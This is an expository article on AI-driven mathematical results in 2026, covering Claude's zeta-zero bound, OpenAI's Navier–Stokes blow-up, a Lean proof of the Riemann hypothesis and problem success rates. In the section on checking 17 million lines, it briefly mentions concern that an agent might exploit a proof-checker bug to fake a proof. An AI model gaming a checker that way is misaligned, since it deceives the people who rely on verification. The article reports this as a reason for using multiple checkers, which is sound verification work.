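The *zeta function* is defined by the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + … when the real part of s is greater than 1. The sum doesn't converge for other values of s, but there is one natural way to extend the function to every complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It also has infinitely many other zeros, all with a real part between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that this real part is always ½, so these zeros all lie on one vertical line, the *critical line*.

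The zeros matter because each one adds a wave to a weighted count of the primes up to x. If the zero has real part β, the height of its wave grows like x^β. When x becomes 100 times larger, the wave from a zero on the critical line becomes 10 times higher, while one from a zero with real part 0.9 would grow about 63 times higher. The hypothesis therefore gives the best possible limit on how much the number of primes can differ from its expected value, as Maier explained in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026).

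### From 41.6 to 67.2 percent

Before the proof, mathematicians could show only that some of the zeros are on the critical line. Because there are infinitely many zeros, they count those with an imaginary part between 0 and T, calculate the share on the line, and let T grow. Until August, the best proven lower bound on this share was 41.6 percent for all large T, although nobody had ever found a zero off the line.

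G. H. Hardy proved in 1914 that infinitely many zeros are on the line. He and J. E. Littlewood later showed that the number of these zeros up to height T grows at least in proportion to T. The total number of zeros grows faster than that, so they had not shown that any positive percentage is on the line. Atle Selberg proved a small positive percentage in 1942, and Norman Levinson reached a third in 1974 with a new method. By 2020, improvements to Levinson's method had raised the figure to 5/12, or 41.6 percent.

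*More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Claude, 2026) uses a method that Hugh Montgomery introduced in 1973 instead of Levinson's. Montgomery assumed the Riemann hypothesis and asked how many zeros are *simple*, meaning that they count only once. He used the primes to estimate a total to which a simple zero contributes 1 and a double zero contributes 4, or 2 per zero, since a double zero counts as two. His estimate gives an average of at most 4/3 per zero, so at most a third of the zeros can be double or of higher multiplicity.

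Farzad Aryan, and later Siegfred Baluyot, Daniel Goldston, Ade Irma Suriajaya and Caroline Turnage-Butterbaugh, showed that the calculation with primes works without assuming the Riemann hypothesis, but they had no general way to interpret the result in terms of zeros. A zero off the critical line has a mirror image on the other side, and such pairs can contribute negative terms that invalidate Montgomery's count.

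Claude got around this with a *quadratic form*, a rule that assigns a number to each function in a large collection. André Weil had shown that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when this number is never negative. Claude restricted the form to a finite family of functions, which turns it into a matrix. Each zero on the line adds a piece with one positive direction, and each mirrored pair off the line adds a piece with one positive and one negative direction. Enrico Bombieri had pointed out in 2000 that the negative directions correspond to zeros off the line.

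The primes determine the sum of the squares of the matrix entries, which is about 4/3 per zero. If the pieces did not overlap, each zero on the line would add at least 1 to this sum and each mirrored pair at least 4, or 2 per zero. At most a third of the zeros could then be off the line, by the same count as Montgomery's with mirrored pairs in place of double zeros. The pieces do overlap, but Claude proved a matrix inequality that gives the same bound. A better choice of functions raises the guaranteed share of zeros on the line from two thirds to 67.2 percent.

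James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, thought the problem had needed a real new idea and that this result seemed to supply one, according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*. The new idea is fairly small. Claude's paper attributes every analytic ingredient to earlier work, and the new part is linear algebra.

### How the run went

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had told an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody had asked it for this result. In a first session, the model tried 650 ideas, and none worked.

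Sumner then told Claude to resume and take a leap of faith. Claude replied that the ideas that had survived its own reviews were known theorems, restatements of the hypothesis, numerical checks or near-tautologies. It wrote that believing harder could not fix that, because a proof either survives review or doesn't, and "confidence is not an input to that". It agreed to try again if it could report honestly on whatever it found.

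Over the next day and a half, Claude coordinated about 60 sub-agents. It had 23 of them try different approaches and told each to test its idea on similar functions for which the equivalent of the Riemann hypothesis is false. An argument that also seemed to prove the hypothesis for those functions had to contain a mistake. Most of the ideas failed quickly.

The new bound came from a sub-agent that was trying to limit the number of negative directions in Weil's form. That plan failed, but the sub-agent noticed that counting the positive directions seemed to put at least half of the zeros on the line. Claude expected this to be wrong and sent the argument to three other sub-agents for review. Each looked for one particular kind of error without seeing the others' work, and none found one. When Sumner asked whether the figure could go higher, another sub-agent found the matrix inequality that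 raised it to two thirds.

Anthropic counted two sub-agents that developed the key ideas, 13 that contributed to them, 30 that tried and failed to find something new, 13 that checked the arguments and two that helped write the paper. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens. The sub-agents also downloaded 54 papers to check that nobody had already proved the result.

Sumner's messages were mostly variants of "keep going" and "believe in yourself". His question about a higher figure was more useful, although it contained no mathematics. Anthropic thinks the encouragement helped the model overcome its doubts, and the prompt that led to the Jacobian counterexample contained similar lines. The evidence that it helped is weak, because Anthropic describes no comparable run without it.

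Alpöge and Ralph Furman, another Anthropic mathematician, then studied the argument. Goldston and Brian Conrey, whose work had held the record from 1989, read the paper. Claude also worked with Eric Easley of Anthropic on a Lean proof.

### Why 100 percent would not have been enough

Even if 100 percent of the zeros were on the critical line, infinitely many could still be off it, and a single one off the line would refute the Riemann hypothesis. Square numbers are a simpler example of this. There are infinitely many of them, but only 1,000 among the first million whole numbers, and their share keeps shrinking toward zero as the range grows. Non-squares therefore make up 100 percent of whole numbers in the sense used for the zeros.

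According to the paper's calculations, neither Claude's method nor any other argument using the same information about pairs of zeros can guarantee that more than about 68.2 percent of zeros are simple. Proving a higher percentage would require facts about the primes that nobody has proved. Even with those facts, the method could not detect exceptions that make up a vanishing share of all zeros.

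Anthropic wrote that it did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Maynard saw no way for them to do so. Both were reasonable judgments about the method, and the proof that appeared three months later started from a different idea.

### The Navier–Stokes question

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, treated as a continuous substance with a velocity at every point. They describe how that velocity changes under pressure, viscosity (internal friction) and any outside force. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that the equations always have solutions in a generalized sense, but he could not show that these solutions stay smooth. The open question was whether an initially smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a *singularity* or *blow-up*.

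In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official description, which contains four statements, A to D, and proving any one of them solves the problem. According to A and B, a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, either in infinite space or in a space that repeats at regular intervals. According to C and D, a smooth flow can break down under a smooth force in the same two settings.

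OpenAI's agents proved C and D, as the company announced on September 8 in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

### How the solution breaks down

The outside force makes blow-up easier to achieve, but C and D require that force to remain smooth even at the moment of blow-up. One can write down a flow that blows up and calculate the force that would produce it, but usually that force becomes infinite too. The infinite speed must therefore come from the motion of the fluid itself.

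In OpenAI's solution, the fluid starts at rest and forms a vortex that spirals inward. The density is constant, so fluid that moves toward the axis has to flow out along it, and the vortex becomes longer and thinner. The fluid spins faster as it nears the axis, as skaters do when they pull in their arms. Viscosity works against this by spreading the motion out.

The total energy stays finite because the fast region keeps shrinking. For example, if the speed doubles while the volume falls to an eighth, the region's energy halves. Near the end, the terms in the equations for acceleration, pressure, momentum transfer and viscosity all become enormous. In the proof, these terms must cancel so precisely that the force needed to balance them remains smooth.

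The result has no immediate practical consequences, because real fluids are made of molecules and cannot move infinitely fast. But it surprised many people in the field. Diego Córdoba of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid said that nobody believed in such a singularity ten years ago, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

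Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the strategy behind the proof. Most researchers were looking for a singularity in computer simulations and then trying to prove that the numerical errors didn't matter. Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 dissertation introduced a method that needs no computer. It builds a flow from infinitely many layers, each of which behaves well by itself, but the combined flow blows up.

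Each layer also needs only a smooth force, but the sum of these forces can be rough. By 2023 the pair had a blow-up with a rough force for a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. The AI models supplied the missing step, a cascade of layers whose total force is smooth. The method came from two people, so the Navier–Stokes result does not contradict Schneier's claim that AI had not yet produced a new conceptual framework.

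### 10,000 agents for 88 hours

OpenAI had been training a new internal model since August 28. On September 1, after hearing rumors that someone had solved two Millennium problems, its researchers set the model to work on all the open ones. They gave statements A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

The researchers also included some easier problems. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents found a blow-up in the Euler equations with no outside force. This made Navier–Stokes look like the most promising target, so OpenAI moved agents to it from the other problems and gave them the Euler solution. Later it used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. OpenAI also switched to a further-trained version of the model partway through.

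The successful group had around 10,000 agents running at once and finished on September 5, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to complete the Lean proof. The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens, more than 4,000 times as many as the zeta-zero result. Quanta Magazine reported that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars.

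The version without an outside force remained open until November. The stronger result from that month removes the force, but its written proof was still incomplete when Terence Tao discussed it on November 20 (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

### The dispute over credit

The rumors that prompted OpenAI's effort concerned Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. The two had spent most of a year working together privately to extend Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method, using models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In August they found a blow-up with a smooth force for the Euler equations, and on August 22 Lean confirmed it. They had not solved a Millennium problem. They published the Euler result just before midnight on September 7, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement.

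Buckmaster says they had to publish early because word of their progress had reached OpenAI, and he apologized for the poor quality of the papers. He stresses that he doesn't know whether OpenAI used their work and that he is not accusing anyone. But he knew of almost nobody else approaching the Clay problem through a smooth force, and he doubts that a model given only the problem statement would settle on this route within days.

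Buckmaster was also worried about Codex, because he and Alpöge had put all their drafts into it. He says he asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions and got no answer. By his account, OpenAI first told him that the model had simply received the problem, but during the same call he learned that a whole team had worked on it, that they had tried easier problems first and that Codex had written the prompt. He turned down two offers, one to publish on successive days and one to write the Navier–Stokes paper without Alpöge and credit the model.

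OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair released it. The company says it contacted them because it believed they had solved Navier–Stokes too, and that it offered them access to its prompts and a joint announcement recognizing their priority. It acknowledges that they were first to the Euler result with a force. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Bubeck said that OpenAI's model solved its version of the Euler problem by totally different means, but that its Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to theirs.

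OpenAI's announcement said anonymized data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but did not rule this out. The next evening, the company said it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system, including through training, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*.

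Both sides agree that news about the pair started OpenAI's effort. The similar method is only weak evidence of any further influence, because two of the four official statements involve a force, OpenAI had assigned agents to both, and the agents could have found Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers on their own. But outsiders can't check OpenAI's denial, because they can't see what it trained its model on.

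Fefferman called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster said Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the Clay prize.

### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge made his next announcement on November 20, in a four-page note on his website. The proof consisted of 175,187 files of Lean code, with no accompanying paper. A machine-written version in ordinary mathematical language had reached more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge considered it too unreadable to publish.

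The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These relatives of the zeta function describe how the primes are distributed among remainders, for example how many end in 1, 3, 7 or 9.

Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of one by the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov, who worked on an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. In that setting, proving the hypothesis amounts to showing that certain equations don't have too many solutions. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that vanishes many times over at every solution. For instance, if a polynomial of degree 1,000 vanishes ten times over at each solution, there can be at most 100 solutions.

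Taking derivatives shows whether a polynomial vanishes several times at a point. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so Stepanov's trick has no obvious equivalent for ordinary primes. The new proof replaces the repeated zeros with *theta lifts*, which turn one highly symmetric function into another with a different kind of symmetry. Each lift serves as one more repetition. Claude suggested using a chain of about √X lifts for the primes up to X, which amazed Alpöge.

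### From a ceiling to the critical line

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the proof into three stages. The first gives an upper bound for certain sums over primes. In the simplest case, such a sum compares a weighted count of the primes and their powers up to y with its expected value. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the difference is at most of the order of √y. When y is a million, the difference is less than 50.

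The first stage proves a weaker result, that a combination of many such sums stays below a bound only slightly larger than √y. It gives no lower bound, and the upper bound holds only when y lies in certain long ranges, each from some number Y to Y^(3/2). There are such ranges with Y arbitrarily large.

The second stage shows that this is enough. A zero to the right of the critical line would add a wave that grows faster than the ceiling. Because the wave swings up as well as down, it would exceed the ceiling in a late enough range, so no zeros lie to the right of the line. The third stage rules out zeros on the left by symmetry, since each would have a mirror image on the right.

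Almost all the difficulty is in the first stage. Its tools include theta lifts and links between symmetric functions and the symmetries of polynomial equations. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, Torres reported.

Using a chain of theta lifts in place of repeated zeros appears to be a new idea, and it is the best candidate so far for the kind of conceptual framework that Schneier and his co-author had found missing. People will need to understand the proof much better before they can say how new the idea is. Claude would also have to share the credit with Alpöge, who brought it to the point where the idea made sense.

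### What Alpöge and Claude each did

Alpöge had dreamed of working on the Riemann hypothesis since childhood, and as a student he tried to learn every tool that might help. His timeline of the proof begins on October 6 with a version of Stepanov's argument. He combined two quite different ideas in a simplified setting, where they gave a very short proof of a famous theorem. He then identified the corresponding situation for the ordinary primes.

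From there Claude did much of the mathematics. Alpöge says Claude far outpaced him near the end, and that he doesn't know some of the theory behind the proof well. The argument came together on the night of Sunday, November 15, and he announced it that Friday, before he had mastered large parts of it. He intends to study the proof and write it up properly.

Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann proof and guided the early work. He contributed much more than Stappers, who gave Claude no mathematical ideas in the odd case of Knuth's problem. The proof is also quite different from the zeta-zero result, where Sumner left all the mathematical choices to the model.

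### Checking 17 million lines

According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, dozens of people had compiled the archive by the day after the announcement, and all of them got the same exported proof. To confirm that the proof was of the right theorem, the communities wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Two independent tools reported that this statement exactly matched Alpöge's theorem.

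Someone could still have cheated by changing the definition of the zeta function inside Mathlib. Sutherland ruled this out by comparing the 8,322 Mathlib files byte for byte with the official versions.

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran a separate series of checks on the university's servers. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reported that in one of these, an independently written checker went through the 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas on which the main theorems depend and found no errors.

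According to Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, the community wanted so many checkers because some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug in one instead of proving the theorem. AI models had become very good at finding such bugs during 2026, but Breitner had not seen an agent exploit one this way unless someone asked it to. A fake Riemann proof would have had to pass several checkers written in different languages, including one that had itself been proved correct.

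On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that the mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on the draft. Within about eight hours, readers using various AI models had written to Vakil about problems in it. The draft was far more readable than Alpöge's archive, but readers had no comparable way to establish whether it was correct.

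### Shorter versions and a readable guide

The day after the announcement, Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide to the proof, written with Claude, Codex and Gemini. The second version, posted a day later, had 265 pages. It covers only the zeta function and is meant to read like a classical number theory paper. It is still unfinished because it reduces the central inequality to 13 hypotheses without fully proving any of them.

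The Lean proof became much shorter within five days. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version written with Claude that proves the same five theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and an edition meant to be easier to read has about 300,000. Rubinstein finished checking the compact edition the next day, and all six kernels he ran accepted it.

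Alpöge had warned that he might have built many strange and inefficient choices into the argument, and predicted that short proofs would follow fairly quickly. The original 17 million lines were therefore a poor measure of how hard the theorem is. Even the shorter version has to include a lot of established theory that isn't in Mathlib.

Knuth's problem needed none of this theory, and Claude's rule for odd m fits in a table of six rows. At 50 lines a page, the compact Riemann proof would fill about 1,500 pages, and the original about 340,000. Knuth took only three days to understand Claude's rule and prove it himself. The Riemann hypothesis had a complete, checked proof from the first day, but two days later the best written guide to it still did not prove the central inequality.

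## Problems attempted in bulk and how often the models succeed

Knuth's note reports Claude's success and also its failure to find a general rule for even m. Most announcements leave such failures out. Readers who gave a model another of Knuth's research exercises and got nothing useful had no reason to write to him, so nobody knows how many such readers there were.

Calculating a success rate requires a list of problems chosen before the models try them and a count of every attempt. A few projects in 2026 came close to providing both.

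### First Proof in February

In February, 11 mathematicians from universities such as Harvard and Stanford published a test called First Proof. It had ten questions from current research, each about the size of a lemma (an intermediate result used in a longer proof). The contributors had already proved the answers but had not published them, so the answers could not have been in any model's training data. They also posted encrypted copies online (*First Proof*, 2026), so they could later show that their proofs existed before the test.

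The test covers only the last stage of research, after someone has found a precise question and a framework for answering it. The organizers chose that stage because it is the easiest to specify.

Publicly available models solved two of the ten problems, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026). OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten and, after hearing from experts, believed that at least five of its proofs were correct. OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least a couple of the problems had been open for years before the contributors solved them.

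These two scores came from different conditions. The rules barred people from supplying mathematical ideas, while OpenAI's week-long effort included some expert feedback. OpenAI also judged its own work.

### The second round in June

The February round was an informal experiment, and the second was a more formal benchmark, according to *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026). This time the organizers themselves tested ChatGPT-5.5 Pro and three *harnesses*, programs that call a language model many times and organize its work. Gilbert writes in *First Proof, Second Proof* that contributors developed candidate problems at a workshop and the organizers selected ten of them.

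Mathematicians then refereed the answers blind and graded each one as essentially flawless, publishable with minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected, according to Harvard CMSA's *First Proof, Second Batch* (2026). The best system got six or seven of the ten basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. Some answers needed minor revisions because of mathematical errors, and others because they did not cite earlier work properly, according to Harvard FAS.

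Nature concluded that the systems fell short of top mathematicians. That comparison is harsh, because specialists had already solved all ten problems before the test began, and few individual mathematicians, if any, could solve six or seven research problems from such a wide range of fields.

Ten problems are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If they were a random sample from a large pool, solving six would be consistent with a true success rate of about 26 to 88 percent. Public models solved two in February, which would be consistent with a rate of about 3 to 56 percent. These ranges overlap, so the scores alone do not prove that the models improved between the two rounds.

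The second round is still the best documented of these tests. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that the organizers published the human and AI solutions, the referee reports, the logs, the code and the costs.

### Aletheia and 700 Erdős problems

First Proof included only questions that its contributors knew had answers. For an open problem, nobody knows how long the shortest proof is, or even whether the statement is true, so success rates are likely to be much lower.

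In Google's study of 700 Erdős problems, DeepMind's agent, Aletheia, correctly resolved 13, or 1.9 percent. Five of those solutions seemed to be new, which is 0.7 percent of the 700.

The study's list of 700 problems is a strength because its size limits cherry-picking. But the success rate soon became outdated. The unit distance problem was still open when Aletheia made its attempts, and OpenAI's model solved it a few months later.

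### Ten results in August

On August 1, OpenAI released results that an internal version of Astra, then its next major model, had produced on ten problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* covers eight areas: the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, error-correcting codes, group theory, operator algebras, extremal combinatorics, the complexity of arithmetic circuits, quantum complexity and lattice-based cryptography.

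The geometry results include a better upper limit on how much of high-dimensional space equal balls can fill. The previous general limit dated from 1978, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Astra Solved Decades-Old Math Problems For $2,000* (2026). In coding theory, the model proved much tighter limits on how large a set of bit strings can be if every two differ in at least a given number of places. Such sets let a receiver correct errors in a message.

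In group theory, the model constructed the first *non-sofic* group. A group is an algebraic system that describes symmetries, and it is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can approximate it as closely as one likes. Before this, nobody knew whether every group is sofic.

The result on Erdős problem 183 concerns coloring the lines between points. Suppose a line joins every two of n points, and each line has one of k colors. How large can n be if no triangle has all three sides the same color? With one color, the answer is 2. With two colors it is 5, as in a pentagon with red sides and blue diagonals. With three colors it is 16.

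Each extra color at least doubles the number of points, because two copies of a good coloring can be combined by using the new color for every line between them. The new color forms no triangle, because two of any three points lie in the same copy.

There is also an upper limit. If we pick any point in a coloring with k colors, no two of the points joined to it by red lines can have a red line between them, so the lines among those points use only the other k − 1 colors. The same is true for every color. The maximum for k colors is therefore at most k times the maximum for k − 1 colors, plus 1. For k = 3 this gives 3 × 5 + 1 = 16, which is the actual maximum.

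These two arguments leave open whether each new color multiplies the number of points by a roughly constant factor or by a growing one. OpenAI's model proved that the growth is *superexponential*, meaning it eventually outpaces 2^k, 10^k and every other fixed number to the power k. This answers Erdős's question, although the exact rate of growth remains unknown.

The problems were hard. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, recalled spending a couple of years of graduate school on one of them. It concerns two players who share entangled particles but cannot communicate, and asks whether their chance of winning every copy of a game falls quickly as they play more copies at once. The model proved that it does.

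### What the $2,000 covers

OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find the ten solutions would cost about $2,000 in total, or an average of $200 per problem, at the prices it charges developers for its Sol model. Willison read the figure as $2,000 for each problem and noted that OpenAI had not reported how many attempts failed. The estimate leaves out the later work, in which people and the model prepared the manuscripts and the model formalized all ten arguments in Lean.

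OpenAI called the ten results "a selection". In September, theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, passed on a rumor that the company had tried about 500 problems, which would mean a success rate of 2 percent. The rumor is weak evidence, but it illustrates how much the price of a solution depends on whether failures are counted. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the whole search would have cost about $100,000, or $10,000 per solution.

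### 722 manuscripts in October

By September 21, the internal model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, OpenAI wrote in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 of the model's manuscripts, covering 372 problems.

This time OpenAI gave the number of problems attempted, about 4,000, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results each came from one prompt to one agent. OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation.

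By OpenAI's count, the model either resolved or made substantial progress on 372 of 4,000 problems, or 9.3 percent, so this figure is not the share it solved. By the same standard, Claude's rule for odd m would put Knuth's problem on the list, even though the rule left even m open.

According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 percent of the 372 problems, or about 234, and solutions to special cases of another 27 percent, or about 100. The remaining tenth are weaker forms of progress. The claimed full solutions amount to about 5.9 percent of the 4,000 attempts.

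Partial progress on a large problem can be worth more than a full solution to a smaller one. In a 199-page paper, the model proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, it also has none with a real part between 0 and 1/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a thin region along each edge of the strip between 0 and 1, and these regions narrowed as the imaginary part grew. The result limits the error in the usual estimate for the number of primes up to x to roughly x^(7/8). The proof did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computation.

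Another paper, on problem 180 in the release, proves Barnette's conjecture that a network has a Hamiltonian cycle if it can be drawn on paper without crossings, every vertex has three edges, every cycle has even length, and removing any two vertices leaves it connected. The corners and edges of a cube form a small example.

By October, most of the model's results were general arguments, and only 78 of the 372 were counterexamples. Gowers had expected in May that computers would find counterexamples more easily than proofs. According to Leech and colleagues, the results also include 90 of the problems on an AI-generated list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. That is at least 18 percent of the list, about twice the overall rate, though OpenAI may have put more effort into the famous problems. The model's successes were therefore not limited to obscure problems.

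### Lean code, repairs and a sign error

All ten August results came with Lean proofs. Leech and colleagues counted Lean proofs for 42 percent of the October results, and OpenAI promised to add more. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* that the collection's introduction warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors.

OpenAI released 722 manuscripts and withdrew three of them less than a day later. One had a sign error that invalidated an argument, and the other two used a construction that depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The proof checker Lean would have rejected a proof with such an error. One of the three manuscripts was about Weil classes, a standard test case for the Hodge conjecture.

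Another 14 manuscripts had needed repairs by October 10, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. In all, 17 of the 722 manuscripts (2.4 percent) had needed repairs or been withdrawn. The true error rate is probably higher, because four days is not enough time to read hundreds of research papers carefully.

The withdrawals also show that an error in one paper can undermine others in the same release that rely on it. The paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions depends on two other new papers from the release, so an error in either would leave a gap in its proof. The problem concerns equations such as y² = x³ − 2, which has the solution x = 3, y = 5. The question is whether an algorithm can decide, for every equation of this kind in any number of unknowns, whether it has a solution in fractions.

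### Failures that nobody reports

Some critics thought the October release was still too vague. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that OpenAI had given no information about its procedure, training methods or failure rate. He overstated the point about the failure rate, because OpenAI had reported the number of problems attempted. His complaint about the procedure is better supported, because OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results.

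A total also doesn't show where the failures are. If most of the roughly 3,600 failures were in geometry, for example, the average of 9.3 percent would mislead both geometers and everyone else. Mathematicians would learn more from the full list of problems with the outcome of each attempt.

Announcements of single results don't even give the number of problems attempted. OpenAI's unit distance result came from a test on a collection of Erdős problems, but the announcement highlighted the one success. Anthropic was unusually open about the hundreds of failed ideas in its zeta-zero project, but those were all approaches to one problem, so they don't show how often Claude succeeds on a typical open problem.

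Companies have a reason to publicize successes, but even people without that motive share the proofs that work and leave failed attempts unreported. Announced results, including the ones described here, are therefore good evidence of what the models can do at their best but poor evidence of how often they succeed.

### Why the rates are hard to compare

The following table shows the tests for which there is some count of attempts.

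| Test | Problems tried | Result | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, February, public models | 10 | 2 solved | 20% |
| First Proof, February, OpenAI's internal model | 10 | at least 5, by OpenAI's estimate | at least 50% |
| First Proof, June, best system | 10 | 6 or 7 basically right | 60–70% |
| Aletheia, Erdős problems | 700 | 13 correct, 5 of them apparently new | 1.9%, 0.7% |
| OpenAI, August | about 500, by rumor | 10 solved or advanced | 2% |
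| OpenAI, October | about 4,000 | 372 solved or advanced, about 234 solved in full | 9.3%, 5.9% |

Specialists had already found proofs for all of the June problems, but had failed for decades to solve many of the October problems. The results are therefore not evidence that models became worse between June and October.

A model's success rate depends on the mix of problems it attempts, even when all of them are open. Suppose a model solves 80 percent of the easier problems and 2 percent of the harder ones. It will solve 41 percent of a list that is half easy, but only about 10 percent of a list in which one problem in ten is easy. Leech and colleagues point out that the October rate was far below the 45 percent OpenAI had announced earlier. A different mix of problems could explain the whole drop, even if the model had not changed.

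The effort spent on each problem matters just as much. A model with a one-in-ten chance of solving a problem has about a 65 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten independent tries. OpenAI's October model mostly got one prompt per problem, while the Navier–Stokes proof took around 10,000 agents, yet each solution counted as one solved problem. In Epoch AI's tests on the hypergraph problem, the same models succeeded on some of their four tries and failed on others.

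*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) gives a template for claims about what AI can do in mathematics, with blanks for the cost, the amount of human supervision, the field, the success rate, and the correctness and quality of the work. The October figure provides several of these, but the referees in June assessed quality much more thoroughly.

Publishing a fixed list of problems before testing is one way to reduce the selection problem. In September, Epoch AI introduced a benchmark of 68 significant Erdős problems, chosen by Thomas Bloom, that were still open in August (Epoch AI, *AI in math*, 2026). Another way is to sample at random. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* uses conjectures that mathematicians stated in their own papers, so neither a company nor an expert picks the ones that look promising.

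Models had already solved some of the easier Erdős problems before Bloom chose the 68, so the remaining problems were probably harder than average. A low score on the 68 could be partly due to those earlier solutions.

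## What people did in each result

Stappers offered no mathematics while Claude found the rule for odd m, but Alpöge worked on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis for about six weeks. A success rate doesn't show this difference because it counts each result as one solved problem. Such cases are easier to compare when we divide the work into eight tasks: choosing the problem, stating it, setting up the run, steering it, supplying ideas, proving the result, checking it and explaining it.

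In the table, "AI" means a model did the task. "None reported" means the people involved described the run and mentioned no such help. "Not disclosed" means the company has not said.

| Result | Chose it | Stated it | Set up the run | Steered it | Supplied ideas | Proved it | Checked it | Explained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knuth, odd m (February) | Knuth; Stappers | Knuth | Stappers | Stappers: restarts, reminders | AI | Knuth | Stappers by computer; Morrison in Lean | Knuth |
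| Knuth, even m (March) | Knuth; Ho | Ho, pointing to Knuth's note | Ho | None reported | AI | AI | Ho by computer; Knuth | AI |
| Unit distance (May) | OpenAI, from a set of Erdős problems; size of set not disclosed | AI | OpenAI | None reported | AI | AI | AI grader; outside mathematicians | Outside mathematicians |
| Jamming identity (June) | Parisi and Zamponi | Parisi and Zamponi | Parisi and Zamponi | 40 prompts | AI, within their 2014 theory | AI | Parisi and Zamponi | AI draft, edited by both |
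| Cycle double cover (July) | OpenAI; reason not disclosed | OpenAI | OpenAI, up to 64 agents | Long prompt on effort and strategy | AI; some hints in the prompt | AI | Graph theorists; Lean | Geelen; Oum |
| Jacobian conjecture (July) | Mathew; Alpöge | Standard conjecture | Alpöge | Encouragement; the rest not disclosed | Not disclosed | Routine calculation | Algebra software; Lean | Tao |
| Zeta zeros (August) | AI, while attempting the Riemann hypothesis | AI | Sumner | Encouragement and one question | AI, from published work | AI | Four mathematicians; Lean | AI; Anthropic's mathematicians |
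| Navier–Stokes (September) | OpenAI | Fefferman | OpenAI, about 10,000 agents | OpenAI: moved agents, passed on ideas | AI, extending a published method | AI | Lean; outside mathematicians | OpenAI |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Alpöge | Standard conjecture | Alpöge | Alpöge, for about six weeks | Alpöge, then AI | Mostly AI | Lean community; Sutherland; Rubinstein | Unfinished |

The odd case of Knuth's problem is the only result for which a person wrote the whole proof. Claude found a rule and tested it on five sizes, and Knuth proved that it always works. From March on, the models wrote the proofs, but a person still set up every run, and people explained most of the results to other mathematicians.

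### Choosing a problem and knowing the answer

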